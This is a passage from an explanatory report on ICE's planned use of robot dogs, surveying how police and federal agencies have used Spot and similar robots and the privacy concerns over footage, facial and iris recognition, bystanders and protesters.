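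ICE has not announced plans to do this, and Boston Dynamics advises against it. *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) warns that the robot isn't intended for use in homes or near children. *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) repeats the warning but allows exceptions where the documentation provides for them. In the arm manual, Boston Dynamics bans use in homes outright and tells people to stay 3 metres away, which most bedrooms are too small to allow.

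| Equipment | What it could capture | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | Colour pictures and distances, from below waist height | Anyone within a few metres; small children and people sitting on the floor are at about face height |
| Panoramic camera | Most of a room in one picture | All nine residents and any guests, including people behind the robot |
| Zoom camera | Letters, medicine labels, school certificates, phone screens | Residents, and absent people such as relatives in photographs or the senders of letters |
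| Thermal camera | Body heat in a dark room, a recently used bed | Anyone hiding or asleep, and people who have just left |
| Microphone | Conversations, names, languages | Residents, someone on a speakerphone, perhaps neighbours |
| Gas and radiation sensors | A gas leak, an unusual radiation reading | Mostly the building, though recent medical treatment with radioactive material can set off a radiation sensor |
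| Distance data | The layout of the rooms and furniture | All three households |

The thermal camera in the 2023 kit would reveal less than people might fear. It can't see through walls, and its readings can be off by 5°C, so it couldn't reliably tell whether a child had a fever.

The recordings would be small enough that storage costs would give ICE no reason to delete them. That thermal camera takes 7.5 pictures a second, or 4,500 in ten minutes. The kit's panoramic camera produces files of about 31 megabytes, so one picture of each of the six rooms would take up less than 200 megabytes, a tiny part of an ordinary memory card.

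If the officers save the video, ICE has pictures of eight people it wasn't looking for. If ICE also sends Boston Dynamics a service log that includes images, the company's engineers may see some of those pictures too. Boston Dynamics might delete its copy six months later while ICE keeps the original. An officer on another case could then run a face search on a still of one of the other parents, even if the robot itself had no facial recognition.

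## How have police and security agencies used robot dogs?

Police have sent robot dogs into flats, usually because someone inside had a weapon and refused to come out. Most police users are bomb squads and SWAT teams, specialist units that deal with armed standoffs. A few forces have tried the robots on more ordinary work, with less success.

### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts State Police were the first force in the United States to use Spot. Their bomb squad borrowed one from August to November 2019, according to WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog* (2019), which used records that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts obtained. Troopers tested the robot and took it to two real incidents. The police gave few details of either, but a spokesman said Spot provided troopers with pictures of suspicious devices and of places where an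 armed person might be hiding.

This was familiar work for the squad, which by 2017 had 18 robots, most of which ran on tracks, and used them every week. The ACLU was more troubled by the lack of rules. Its records request turned up no policy on robots, and the police didn't tell WBUR whether they had one. Kade Crockford of the ACLU wanted state law to set minimum protections, and was worried about weapons as well as surveillance. In 2016, police in Dallas had used a bomb disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a sniper who had shot and killed five officers. Thor Eells, head of the National Tactical Officers Association, replied that existing law protected people, because police would need a warrant to send a robot into someone's house.

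The force bought a Spot in 2020 and another in 2022. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reported that each cost about $250,000 with extras and that state grants covered most of the bill. In 2024, one of the robots helped assess a chemical waste accident at a middle school in North Andover.

The best-known case of police sending a robot dog into danger in place of a person happened the same year. A man in Hyannis took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in Spot to corner him, then used tear gas and arrested him. Trooper John Ragosa, who drove the robot, told Kelly that the man was "stunned" by it. *Department of Homeland Security to use robot dogs in raids* (Morris, 2024) describes what appears to be the same standoff, in which the robot was shot but no officer was hurt. The state police said that using the robot had spared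 them from sending in people at that stage and "may have prevented" an exchange of gunfire with an officer.

### Temperature checks in Honolulu

The Honolulu Police Department spent $150,000 of federal pandemic relief money on a Spot. At a city-run camp for homeless people, the robot took temperatures and carried a tablet for interviews and medical appointments. Officers used it there more than 100 times in 2021, according to Honolulu Civil Beat (2025). Usage logs obtained by Vice show that they also often assigned the robot to "dinner" duty.

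The department had a reasonable argument for buying Spot, because staff who had been near an infected resident had to quarantine for two weeks or until a doctor cleared them. Mike Lambert, the officer who presented the programme to the city council, estimated that the robot could save thousands of dollars a day. But the department gave Civil Beat no infection figures to support its statement that Spot had reduced the spread of the virus. The ACLU of Hawaii called using a robot in homeless people's healthcare "dehumanizing". The US Treasury's inspector general reviewed the spending after complaints and found it legally permissible.

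Honolulu's police originally used the robot to check for fevers, but they haven't used it since 2021. It went to the department's major events division and then, in May 2024, to its IT staff. By March 2025, programmers were considering whether it could help with "searches and surveillance". The robot doesn't threaten anyone's privacy while it sits unused, but Honolulu's experience shows how easily an agency can start looking for new uses once the original one has ended.

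### New York gives its robot back, then buys two

The New York Police Department (NYPD) leased a Spot in 2020 and nicknamed it Digidog. Officers took it to a hostage situation in the Bronx and, in spring 2021, to a domestic dispute in public housing that may have involved a gun. Police said the robot played no active role in the second incident, according to Gizmodo's *NYPD was forced to abandon ‘digidog’*, but its presence started a public argument. GBH (2021) reported that the backlash drew on calls to cut the police budget and fears of militarised policing. The department ended its $94,000 contract in April 2021, about three months early, after using the robot in the field six times.

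In April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams announced in Times Square that the city was bringing back Digidog. *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*, a University of Michigan policy memo (Pusic and Garon, 2024), reports that the city bought two robots and supporting equipment for roughly $750,000. The money came from asset forfeiture, the seizure of property connected to crime.

A 2020 city law requires the NYPD to disclose its surveillance technology and the data it collects. The Legal Aid Society accused the department of failing to explain properly how it would use the robots, and asked the NYPD's inspector general to investigate. The robot returned more because of politics than because of its record. Adams had won office partly because of concern about crime, and the robot's six outings, including at least one in which it did nothing, could hardly have shown whether it was useful.

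### Los Angeles keeps a log

Los Angeles set conditions before its police received a robot dog. On 23 May 2023 the city council voted 8–4 to accept a Spot worth $277,917, donated by the Los Angeles Police Foundation. The council required quarterly reports on each use, its outcome and any problems. The vote followed more than an hour of public comment against the donation, according to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog': Council OKs proposal to accept donation of controversial device* (2023). One opponent complained to LAist that public housing was among the first places where police had used such robots.

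The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) also published limits on the use of its robot dog in *QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle NR23126lr* (2023). Officers may use it for incidents such as hostage situations, barricaded suspects, explosives, chemical hazards and natural disasters. They may not use it for routine patrols or covert surveillance, or fit it with facial recognition or any weapon, including a non-lethal one. The commander at the scene must approve each use, as must the head of the counter-terrorism bureau or a designated deputy.

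These conditions have produced an unusually detailed public record. The table draws on NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD reports 2 more uses of its robotic dog*, ABC7's *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using* (2023), and the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025).

| Date | Situation | What the robot did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
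| August 2023 | Wounded, armed man in a strip mall | Dragged a rifle away from him | Arrest |
| 17 October 2023 | Man who had fired into his upstairs neighbours' floor | Gave officers a view from the hallway | Arrest after police used chemical agents |
| 8 November 2023 | Man with a gun on a bus | Blocked his way to the gun | Surrender |
| 2 September 2024 | Search for more suspects after a police shooting | Checked the yard and several rooms, and opened one door before its gripper camera failed | Officers and a police dog finished the search and found nobody |
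| 21 December 2024 | Man wanted for an assault with a sword | Searched the neighbouring flat, where its thermal camera picked up possible body heat under a pile of belongings | The man came out and police arrested him |
| 11 February 2025 | Man with a gun, possibly in a shed | Searched around the shed and kept him in view when he came out with a pistol | He fled, and police arrested him later |
| 27 March 2025 | Man with a rifle in a block of flats; police had fired at the scene | Checked a route through the building after his arrest | Officers finished the search |

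Audacy's *When is the LAPD robot dog deployed?* reports that police also used the robot in Van Nuys in late January 2024. That makes eight known uses in about two years, or nearly $35,000 of the purchase price per use, not counting training and repairs. The cost per use will fall if the robot lasts, but it is clearly a tool for rare emergencies.

The police gave reasons for using a legged robot. The yard in September had thick vegetation and obstacles that would have hindered a tracked robot. At the shed, low branches also ruled out a drone. In March, officers first flew a drone into the building, saw clothes and debris on the floor, and sent Spot because the mess could have obstructed a robot's tracks.

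The December search is more troubling for privacy. Officers had first asked for the robot to deal with the suspect's flat, then found signs that he had climbed through a window into the one next door. They searched the neighbour's flat, although they didn't suspect the neighbour, and found the man there. Police presented the search as a success, but their report doesn't state whether the neighbour was at home or had agreed to the search, or what happened to any pictures of the flat.

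The LAPD promised to archive all digital evidence from the robot's cameras, but the operator at the shed recorded the incident with his body camera and not with the robot. The department still concluded that all four deployments that year had followed its procedures.

In September 2024 the council cut the reports from four a year to two, which is still far more than most forces publish. The reports are useful because they include a camera failure and searches that found nobody, which a police force choosing its own examples would probably have left out.

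### How many forces have one?

More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot by November 2025, according to figures that Boston Dynamics gave Kelly. This is the latest published count, but it can't be used as a total for American police forces with robot dogs because it includes Canadian teams and leaves out other manufacturers' machines. It also counts teams rather than robots, and Houston alone has three robots.

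The company had about 2,000 Spots in operation worldwide at the time, most of them with industrial customers. Its head of policy, Brendan Schulman, told Kelly that police interest had surged over the previous two years. In May 2024, Pusic and Garon had written that wide adoption by police and local government did not appear imminent. Sixty teams may not amount to wide adoption, but the robots are no longer a novelty limited to a few large cities.

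Seattle's bomb squad, one of the newest buyers, paid $360,000 for a Spot with a federal emergency management grant. The city council approved the grant in April 2026 after an assessment of privacy and security risks. Police said they don't use facial recognition on the robot, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). They plan to buy a second one but haven't disclosed how often they have used the first or why they need another.

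### Federal agencies at the border and elsewhere

DHS announced in 2022 that it was training robot dogs to help secure the Mexican border. They came from Ghost Robotics, a rival of Boston Dynamics that markets its robots to police and the military. Crime and Justice News reported in *Can 'Robot Dogs' Help Secure The U.S.-Mexican Border?* that a DHS spokesperson considered the border region a good place for a machine because it is "an inhospitable place for man and beast". Activists argued that surveillance technology had already made the border more dangerous for migrants.

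The border machines were officially called "automated ground surveillance vehicles", according to 6abc. They could send live data to headquarters and run for four hours on a battery, but couldn't make arrests. Officials gave no date for deploying them, but robot dogs were watching for people at the border by April 2025, according to The Star. ICE, by contrast, says it wants its robots to inspect dangerous places.

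The Secret Service used its Spot robot for a simpler job, patrolling Mar-a-Lago. A photograph published by FedScoop shows it there on 18 November 2024, when Trump was president-elect. The estate has a fixed boundary, which suits a robot that can repeat a route, and the estate's owner wants the protection. The patrols therefore offer little evidence of how the same robot would work in a stranger's home.

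A closer comparison is the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that investigates gun and bomb crimes. In November 2024, it asked small businesses for offers connected with portable, four-legged robots (ATF, 2024). It is unclear whether ATF was ordering new machines, because the request describes its purpose as establishing and maintaining software for the robots. But ATF said explicitly that its Special Response Teams, roughly its SWAT units, would use the robots when carrying out "high-risk warrants", and ICE has not explicitly said that its officers would do the same.

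DHS has also assessed the type of robot that ICE bought. Its Science and Technology Directorate took emergency crews to El Paso, Texas, to try RADeCO's Cerberus along with radios that relay signals to one another. In October 2026, a month after ICE placed its order, the department described the assessment in a release carried by Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026). The department envisioned tactical teams working deep inside buildings and bomb technicians inspecting dangerous areas, but it published no results.

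In the release, DHS listed a manipulation arm among the Cerberus's features. ICE could have ordered a different version, but its robots now seem more likely than not to have arms.

### NEO, and the puzzle of who made it

NEO is a robot dog belonging to the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, a part of DHS that trains officers from many agencies. The centers' director, Benjamine Huffman, described the robot to police at a border security conference in Texas in 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a transcript of his remarks through a public records request and shared it with 404 Media.

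According to 404 Media's *DHS Has a DoS Robot to Disable Internet of Things 'Booby Traps'*, NEO can enter a building ahead of officers, send them video and sound, and let them talk to people inside. It can also disrupt connected devices in a home, such as doorbell cameras and voice assistants. Huffman said that DHS started researching the danger from such devices after a man suspected of child sexual abuse in Florida saw FBI agents through his doorbell camera in 2021 and opened fire, killing two and injuring three.

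The Florida shooting is a serious reason to want to stop suspects from watching officers arrive. But the same capability could cut off a resident's camera while it was recording a raid, or a device someone inside needed to call for help. Huffman described what NEO could do but did not describe a raid in which officers had used it, and a training centre may keep a robot mainly for demonstrations. Morris's headline that DHS would use robot dogs in raids makes the plan sound more settled than Huffman's remarks do.

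404 Media identified NEO as a modified Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics. But in February 2026 the training centres gave Boston Dynamics a maintenance order with "NEO maintenance" in its title, according to Federal Compass. Boston Dynamics is unlikely to service a competitor's robot.

Both accounts could be right if the training centres replaced the first NEO with a Spot and kept the name, or if they have more than one NEO. 404 Media may also have misidentified the original. Ghost Robotics' name for its product is almost identical to the procurement term for any robot dog, and Huffman doesn't name a manufacturer in any of the remarks 404 Media quoted. The contract is good evidence that the robot called NEO in 2026 came from Boston Dynamics, but the make of the robot Huffman described in 2024 remains unclear.

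### The 2026 World Cup

FIFA, football's world governing body, used four Spot robot dogs at the 2026 World Cup through its sponsorship deal with Hyundai. Axios (2026) reported that two worked at the International Broadcast Center in Dallas and two at the stadium in New Jersey. They patrolled the perimeter and alerted security staff to possible threats. A live police dog sniffed the cars outside the Dallas centre.

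Before the tournament, a TikTok user claimed that robots in Dallas were scanning ticket holders' faces. Deseret News (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics denied this and said the robots had no facial recognition. The claim also fit poorly with the robots' location, since FIFA had put them at a broadcast centre, while the matches were at a stadium in nearby Arlington.

Boston Dynamics also told IoT Insider that the robots wouldn't do surveillance. But its own article about the tournament promoted patrol software that photographs people when it detects them, and called Spot's latest features a "great fit" for FIFA. The company's statement is true only if surveillance is defined narrowly, because photographing people near a perimeter is ordinarily considered surveillance even if nobody identifies them.

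FIFA's security chief, G.B. Jones, called the robots "a valuable resource" in the company's article, but neither he nor Boston Dynamics gave the number of patrols or alerts, or an example of a threat that a robot had found. Hyundai supplied more than 1,500 vehicles and robots for the tournament and was using the event as a showcase, according to eWeek's *World Cup ‘Robot Dogs’ Put Stadium Security Tech on Display*. Because Hyundai had reason to want the robots there whether or not they improved security, their presence is weak evidence that they made the World Cup safer.

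The public also learned little about the footage. Štandard's *Little Dog Is Watching You* described security staff watching live video at consoles and deciding when to call the police. The Slovak outlet said it was unclear how long the recordings were kept. It also said the robots did not operate autonomously, which conflicts somewhat with Boston Dynamics' account of regular patrols. Perhaps the robots walked their routes by themselves while people watched the video and made the decisions.

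Mexico's robots at the tournament were a separate and more confrontational project. The municipality of Guadalupe, home to Monterrey's World Cup stadium, spent about 2.5 million pesos ($145,700) on four robot dogs for its police. They appear to be Go2 robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, according to heise online's *FIFA World Cup 2026*. Each cost roughly $36,000, including police equipment, about a tenth of the price Seattle paid, though the Go2 is a much smaller machine.

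An officer drives each robot remotely and can give orders through its speaker. Mexico News Daily's *Robot dog pack will guard fans at Monterrey's World Cup stadium* (2026) reported that the mayor suggested sending the robots to fights and to incidents involving drunk people. He said the idea came after two officers died on patrol the previous year. In a staged demonstration, police sent a robot into an abandoned building and used it to order an armed man to surrender.

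Guadalupe tested the robots at a club match in February, where they patrolled entrances and looked under vehicles. By the World Cup they were on duty around the stadium, and the Nuevo León State Police had a robot dog there too, according to Gulf News' *The FIFA World Cup has robot security dogs in Mexico*. The LAPD's rules prohibit using its robot for routine patrols like those in Guadalupe.

### Do robot dogs prevent injuries?

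The strongest evidence that robot dogs help comes from cases where a robot did something that might have endangered an officer. The Massachusetts robot took gunfire. The Los Angeles robot pulled a rifle away from an armed man and later showed its operator that another man was carrying a pistol. These are real advantages, and the fact that police reported them is not a good reason to dismiss them.

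These records don't show how many injuries the robots prevented. Without Spot, police would rarely send an officer straight through the door. They could wait, negotiate, fly a drone or use a tracked robot, so Spot should be compared with the best of those options. The LAPD's notes about branches and debris explain why some of the alternatives wouldn't have worked, but they can't show that an officer would have been hurt.

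In two of the four deployments the LAPD logged from July 2024 to June 2025, police had opened fire before anyone sent for the robot, so Spot may have made the later searches safer but came too late to prevent the shootings. To reduce police gunfire, robots would need to be at the scene early, and few forces have enough of them for that.

No published study appears to have measured whether robot dogs reduce injuries to officers, suspects or bystanders. Pusic and Garon judged the robots' returns limited based on their price and the rarity of hostage situations and bomb scares, not on injury counts. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, told Kelly that the question was whether the extra mobility of legs justified the cost and complexity, which is still unresolved.

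It would be difficult to tell from one city's records whether robot dogs keep officers safer. If, for illustration, an officer were hurt in one of every 50 armed standoffs, Los Angeles police could expect only 0.16 injuries across eight standoffs without a robot. Eight standoffs with a robot and no injuries would therefore be almost no evidence that the robot helped.

Pooling records would help show whether robot dogs reduce injuries to officers. If 60 teams each used a robot four times a year, they would have 240 cases annually. At the same assumed rate, an officer would be injured in about five of those cases if police had no robots. A robot that halved the risk would reduce that to two or three, a difference that could easily be luck in any single year. Researchers would need several years of records from many forces, including similar standoffs that police handled without a robot dog.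 ICE alone, with perhaps five to eight robots, would take a very long time to collect enough cases, even if it published every use.

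## What do privacy experts fear, and how does ICE answer?

Besides remarking on a camera-equipped dog that can open doors, Will Owen of S.T.O.P. objected to ICE's spending. In the statement FedScoop printed, he accused the Trump administration of giving ICE an "unprecedented slush fund" for spyware that terrorised immigrants, protesters and observers, and he asked Congress to rein in the agency's spending. The robots are a small part of that spending. Earlier in 2026, S.T.O.P. condemned a $12 million ICE contract for software that maps people's daily routines using data from their phones, Wi-Fi connections and smart devices. That contract cost several times as much as the robot order. Owen seems to object mainly to ICE being able to buy whatever it likes, and the robot dog is an easily understood example.

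Two months before ICE's forecast, the University of Michigan policy programme STPP had already urged Congress to stop funding the agency's surveillance technology and to set up formal oversight of how DHS uses what it has (*Understanding ICE Surveillance*, 2026).

Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, wanted ICE to explain how the machines would work without violating people's rights. Privacy advocates also asked how ICE would store the footage, how long it would keep it and whether it would use facial recognition. ICE's reply to FedScoop addressed none of these points, and the agency's record gives little reason to expect a fuller answer soon. According to *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards that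 the Trump administration set for federal use of AI.

The ACLU's objections to police robot dogs go back to the Massachusetts trial in 2019. The ACLU of Massachusetts later backed a bill that would require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency. The Rhode Island branch went further and supported a bill to generally ban police use of robot dogs, which died in committee, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island's *Ban on "Robot Dogs" (H 6071, S 409)* (2023). The two bills reflect different objections, since supporters of a warrant rule accept that police may sometimes need the robot.

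Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told Kelly in 2025 that states, and ideally Congress, should pass laws setting out appropriate uses. She didn't expect such laws soon, so she also wanted police to disclose what they had and elected local bodies to have a say. Immigrant groups have opposed ICE's surveillance more broadly. The Seattle Immigrant Rights Action Group, S.T.O.P. and dozens of others signed a letter, published by Fight for the Future (2026), that called for defunding ICE's surveillance. They wrote it in January, seven months before the robot forecast, so it is evidence of their general position, not their view of Spot.

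### ICE's case for the robots

ICE made its fullest case to WBUR, in a report that NHPR also carried. It said the robot would enter potentially dangerous places and send back live information, so officers would know more before deciding whether to go in and, when possible, could resolve the incident from outside. ICE said this would protect both the public and its own staff, and noted that other police forces use the same machine. It has also said that the robot will not replace officers or their judgement and that its technology follows existing law enforcement policies. A DHS official promised NBC News that the robots will not make arrests.

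Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, used Spot in roughly this way in 2022. They sent one up to a man who had crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, to watch him and see whether he was armed, Kelly wrote.

Raids are dangerous for residents as well as officers, and critics have paid too little attention to the idea of resolving incidents without going in. Norelly Mejías Cáceres was asleep in her Chicago flat with her husband and young son one night in autumn 2025 when immigration officers knocked. She told NPR that they pointed guns at the family and that she fainted. A robot that found a couple and a small child might have let officers lower their guns, or call the family out over a loudspeaker. An officer driving a robot from the stairwell would also have no reason to shoot in self-defence if a frightened resident picked up a kitchen knife. ICE has presented Spot mostly as a way to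 protect officers, but residents could benefit at least as much.

Sending the robot in first is probably an improvement if officers would otherwise have broken down the door, but it adds a search if they would have waited outside or gone away. An agency that can look inside at little risk to its staff may also decide to look more often. ICE hasn't explained which situation it has in mind.

The promise about arrests rules out very little, since Spot can't handcuff anyone. Owen and Kunkler worry about what ICE's officers will choose to do with the robot, and the promise about judgement doesn't address that because it leaves the choice to those officers. It would reassure someone who feared that software would choose whom to detain.

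ICE's appeal to existing policy depends on officers following it. Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (November 2026) summarised an investigation which found that ICE officers were scanning number plates at random despite DHS privacy limits. If that is accurate, written policy did not restrain officers using a much simpler tool.

### Identifying people from footage

ICE already has better tools than a robot dog for identifying people. One is Mobile Fortify, a phone app the agency has used since about mid-2025. An officer points the phone at a person's face, and the app uses a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) system to compare the picture with government records. It can also check fingerprints. Olga Fedorova, a photojournalist who followed immigration agents around Minneapolis, said the person's face filled the phone's screen during the search. Everyone she saw agents scan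 appeared to be Hispanic, she said in NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026).

The app makes mistakes. Stephen Manning, an immigration lawyer in Oregon, represented a farmworker whom agents scanned twice after stopping the van she was riding in. He said both results were wrong, and the agents detained her anyway. DHS defended the app by saying it uses a "deliberately high matching threshold".

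A threshold matters because face-matching software only scores how similar two faces are, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. Suppose a program wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A search through five million photographs would return about five strangers. Raising the threshold reduces that number, but the program will also miss more of the people it should recognise.

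DHS's answer reasonably addresses the fear of false matches. But it does little to answer the lawyers who told NPR that officers had detained their clients after the app failed to identify them, because no threshold helps if officers ignore the result. Spot's pictures would probably make errors more common, since its body cameras look up at people from below waist height, often in bad light.

ICE's other main tool scans the unique pattern of a person's iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. In May 2026 the agency awarded BI2 Technologies, a Massachusetts company, just over $25 million for 1,570 handheld scanners and access to its app and database. BI2's previous one-year contract was worth $4.6 million, according to FedScoop's *ICE to spend $25M on iris recognition technology*. The scanners connect to more than five million booking records, including arrest and jail data from 47 states.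 They can also read fingerprints and faces, so the system still works if one method fails. BI2 has no public plans to seek FedRAMP authorisation, the federal government's security approval for cloud services.

Justin Smith, a former Colorado sheriff who now runs the National Sheriffs' Association, made a case for these devices. His deputies used BI2's app when they were looking for a particular person and met someone without identification. Without it, they would have had to take that person into custody to check fingerprints. A scan can rule out someone who isn't the person they want in seconds, and Smith could see the same advantage in targeted immigration enforcement. But he also told NPR that any technology with access to private information could be abused.

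Mejías said that after she came round, officers held a smartphone to her face and told her to open her eyes wide, and were then able to identify her. She had a pending asylum case. The government detained and eventually deported her. Nicole Hallett, the law professor whose clinic represents her, thinks the officers scanned her irises. That is plausible, but Mejías had been crying and her eyes were swollen, so they might have made the same request for an ordinary face scan. Hallett's larger complaint, that the officers knew nothing about Mejías until they pointed the device at her, applies to either kind of scan.

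No public record links Mobile Fortify or the iris scanners to the robots. The scanners would also be awkward to use with robots, because a person generally has to look into the device from close up. ICE already has 1,570 scanners and an app on officers' phones, so five to eight robots would add almost nothing when officers are standing in front of the person they want to identify.

The robots could instead photograph places officers haven't entered, and ICE could later run the pictures through Clearview AI. DHS told NPR that Mobile Fortify doesn't use social media or other public data, but Clearview has collected billions of images from the internet. ICE also wants more officers to run face searches. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give an app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

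ICE's statements about the robots don't mention face searches. The Los Angeles police banned facial recognition on their robot. A similar ICE ban that also covered face searches of saved footage would address most of this fear.

### Bystanders and children at home

A robot searching an occupied home will film people officers aren't looking for, and what happens to any saved pictures of them probably matters more than the search itself.

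Some of the people in the pictures will be children. Mejías's son was in the first year of primary school when officers came to the flat. An ACLU review of more than 1,200 actions by ICE and the police forces working with it also documented school lockdowns (ACLU of New Jersey, *We Documented 1,200+ Actions by ICE. Here's What We Found*, 2026). Neither example involved a robot, but they are evidence that ICE's operations affect children who are not its targets. A small child's face changes quickly, so an old picture would be of limited use for a face search, but the recording would still show who was living with whom at that address.

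Adults are easier to find again because many have a driving licence photograph on file. By 2022 ICE had scanned the licence photographs of one in three Americans, according to a Georgetown University study cited by NPR. A citizen with no immigration record may therefore already be in a collection of photographs that ICE can search.

Records about one member of a household can also be linked to another. Elle, a Minneapolis woman who often observed ICE in her neighbourhood, told NPR that officers called her by her wife's name. The car she drove was registered to her wife. That mistake was harmless enough, but a similar one in a shared flat could link a lodger to a family they barely know.

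Other agencies may receive such records. Court documents from Maine show how ICE's data on people in its records can feed into CBP's screening of travellers, according to Kimery (2026), *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. Palantir is the software company that supplies ICE's case management system. The documents concern people who observed ICE, and they don't establish that video from a robot would follow the same path. Still, finding out what happens to a picture of a bystander requires asking about the other systems that might receive it, as well as the robot and its tablet.

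ICE says the robot would help keep the public safe, but it hasn't said whether it would blur, separate or delete pictures of people it wasn't looking for. Deleting them within days, unless someone needed them as evidence, would remove much of the privacy risk without reducing Spot's ability to find gas leaks.

### Protesters and observers

Spot could stand at the edge of a demonstration and film faces, banners and number plates with its zoom camera. Nobody has produced evidence that ICE plans this, but privacy experts fear it because of what immigration agents have already done to people who watch them.

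In late January 2026, a Minneapolis woman named Emily followed an ICE vehicle into a car park. Someone in the vehicle photographed her and her car. She told NPR that when she decided to leave, the vehicle turned and braked beside her, and a masked agent called her by name and read out her home address. Emily was too frightened to go home and waited in a restaurant for hours. More than 30 people described similar encounters in sworn statements for an ACLU lawsuit in Minnesota.

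In Portland, Maine, Colleen Fagan filmed agents who appeared to be recording her face and number plate. When she asked why, one said they had "a nice little database" and that she was now "considered a domestic terrorist". Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, later told Congress that the agency had no database of protesters.

Both statements could be close to the truth. The agent may have been trying to scare Fagan, and ICE may have no dedicated list of protesters. But ICE doesn't need one to find someone like Emily, because an officer who photographs a number plate can look up the owner's name and address in state vehicle records. Lyons' denial also doesn't cover records about observers in ICE's ordinary systems, which are the kind Kimery described.

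Government lawyers deny that agents have violated the Constitution. When asked why agents were showing observers that they knew the observers' names and addresses, DHS told NPR that it doesn't reveal its methods. According to the think tank Brookings, ICE's leaders have claimed authority to use "all available tools" to investigate networks of anti-ICE protesters, including US citizens. Those tools would include a robot dog with a camera.

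Immigration agencies have also watched protests with equipment meant for other places. In June 2025 they flew Predator drones, a type built for war zones, over demonstrations against ICE raids in Los Angeles, according to a statement by S.T.O.P. (2025) citing 404 Media. When EFF warned in 2022 that robot dogs for the border could spread inland, it cited CBP's earlier use of border drones over a protest in Minneapolis. Brookings also noted reports that ICE may have used cell-site simulators at protests, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the drones. These devices imitate a mobile phone mast and collect data from nearby phones.

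Still, Spot would be a poor choice for watching a crowd. A drone sees further and stays out of people's way, and an officer's phone takes a better picture of a face than a camera at knee height. Intimidation is the more realistic worry, because people notice a robot dog walking towards them, and being seen was part of what made photographing Emily useful to the agents.

ICE has not publicly ruled out taking a robot to a protest, and a commander could easily call an angry crowd "tactically uncertain". If the robots are for tunnels and suspicious packages, ICE would lose nothing by promising not to film demonstrations with them.

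### From hazards to ordinary arrests

An agency can widen its use of a tool without anyone deciding to mislead the public. It buys the tool for rare emergencies, so the tool sits unused most of the time. Officers have trained on it and want to use it, and it seems sensible to do so on a job only slightly less dangerous than the last one. After enough of these jobs, the tool becomes part of normal work.

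ICE's use of Clearview is the best-documented example. DHS reported in January 2025 that ICE restricted the face-search service to investigations of child sexual exploitation and abuse. That September, ICE signed a new $3.75 million contract and added "assaults against law enforcement officers" to the purposes, according to RSN. Assaulting an officer is a serious crime, but the addition expanded the permitted uses less than a year after DHS described the original limit.

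DHS has similarly expanded its use of administrative subpoenas, which let an agency demand information without a judge's approval. It typically sent them to technology companies in cases involving serious crimes such as child abuse. More recently, it has used them to try to unmask anonymous accounts that criticise immigration enforcement. Sherman Austin, who runs an Instagram account about ICE activity, learned of one in September 2025, days after he shared a post identifying an agent. DHS gave "Officer Safety/Doxing" as its reason.

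Data can end up being used further from its original purpose than equipment can. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, now shares with ICE the home addresses that immigrants without legal status gave to get medical care. Those addresses help supply ELITE, a Palantir app that shows where people who may be deportable are likely to live. One agent compared the app to Google Maps.

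Limits an agency sets for itself can also disappear when its leaders change. The Independent reported that immigration agencies cut back their use of commercial phone-location data under President Biden, but that ICE later moved to buy it again. Individual officers can also abuse a tool, even when their department's purpose stays the same. The Next Web compared the robots to Flock's license-plate cameras, which spread across thousands of American towns and were allegedly used by some officers to look up people they knew.

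Other limits have held. In Los Angeles, where the city council set conditions on the use of Spot, all seven uses that police described in detail involved a weapon or a police shooting. Austin and another user asked a court to block two DHS subpoenas, and DHS withdrew both. Steve Loney of the ACLU of Pennsylvania told NPR that DHS had withdrawn its subpoenas in every challenge he knew of. Semafor reported that Boston Dynamics dropped a sale of Spot to a police equipment supplier after employees objected to fitting the robots with stun grenades, which they feared police would use against protesters.

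In each of these cases, a city council, a court or a company's own engineers could object and be heard, so limits on the tool didn't depend on the police restraining themselves. The robots' critics don't yet have an equivalent check inside ICE. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the manufacturer couldn't step in during a live operation either.

These examples don't show how often tools are used beyond their original purpose, because reporters and advocacy groups look for cases where that happens. A bomb robot used only to inspect suspicious packages doesn't make the news. The examples do show that a stated purpose doesn't guarantee ICE will use its robots only for hazardous jobs, but they don't show that routine use is inevitable.

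Cost also makes routine use of Spot less likely. ICE could widen Clearview's purpose by adding a few words to a contract, and every office could then use the software at once. Spot is of little use in ordinary arrests on the street or at a workplace, and ICE would have to buy many more of the robots to use them for everyday work. A second, larger order or a programme to train drivers at field offices would therefore be a better warning sign of routine use than anything in the present contract.

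Robot use is more likely to spread through a broad reading of the word "dangerous". The border tunnels that Terpstra mentioned clearly qualify, but officers can expect resistance at many homes, and the promise about arrests doesn't rule out sending a robot in first. LAPD commanders face a similar temptation to read the word broadly, but they have to explain each case to people outside the department.

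### How people react to a police robot

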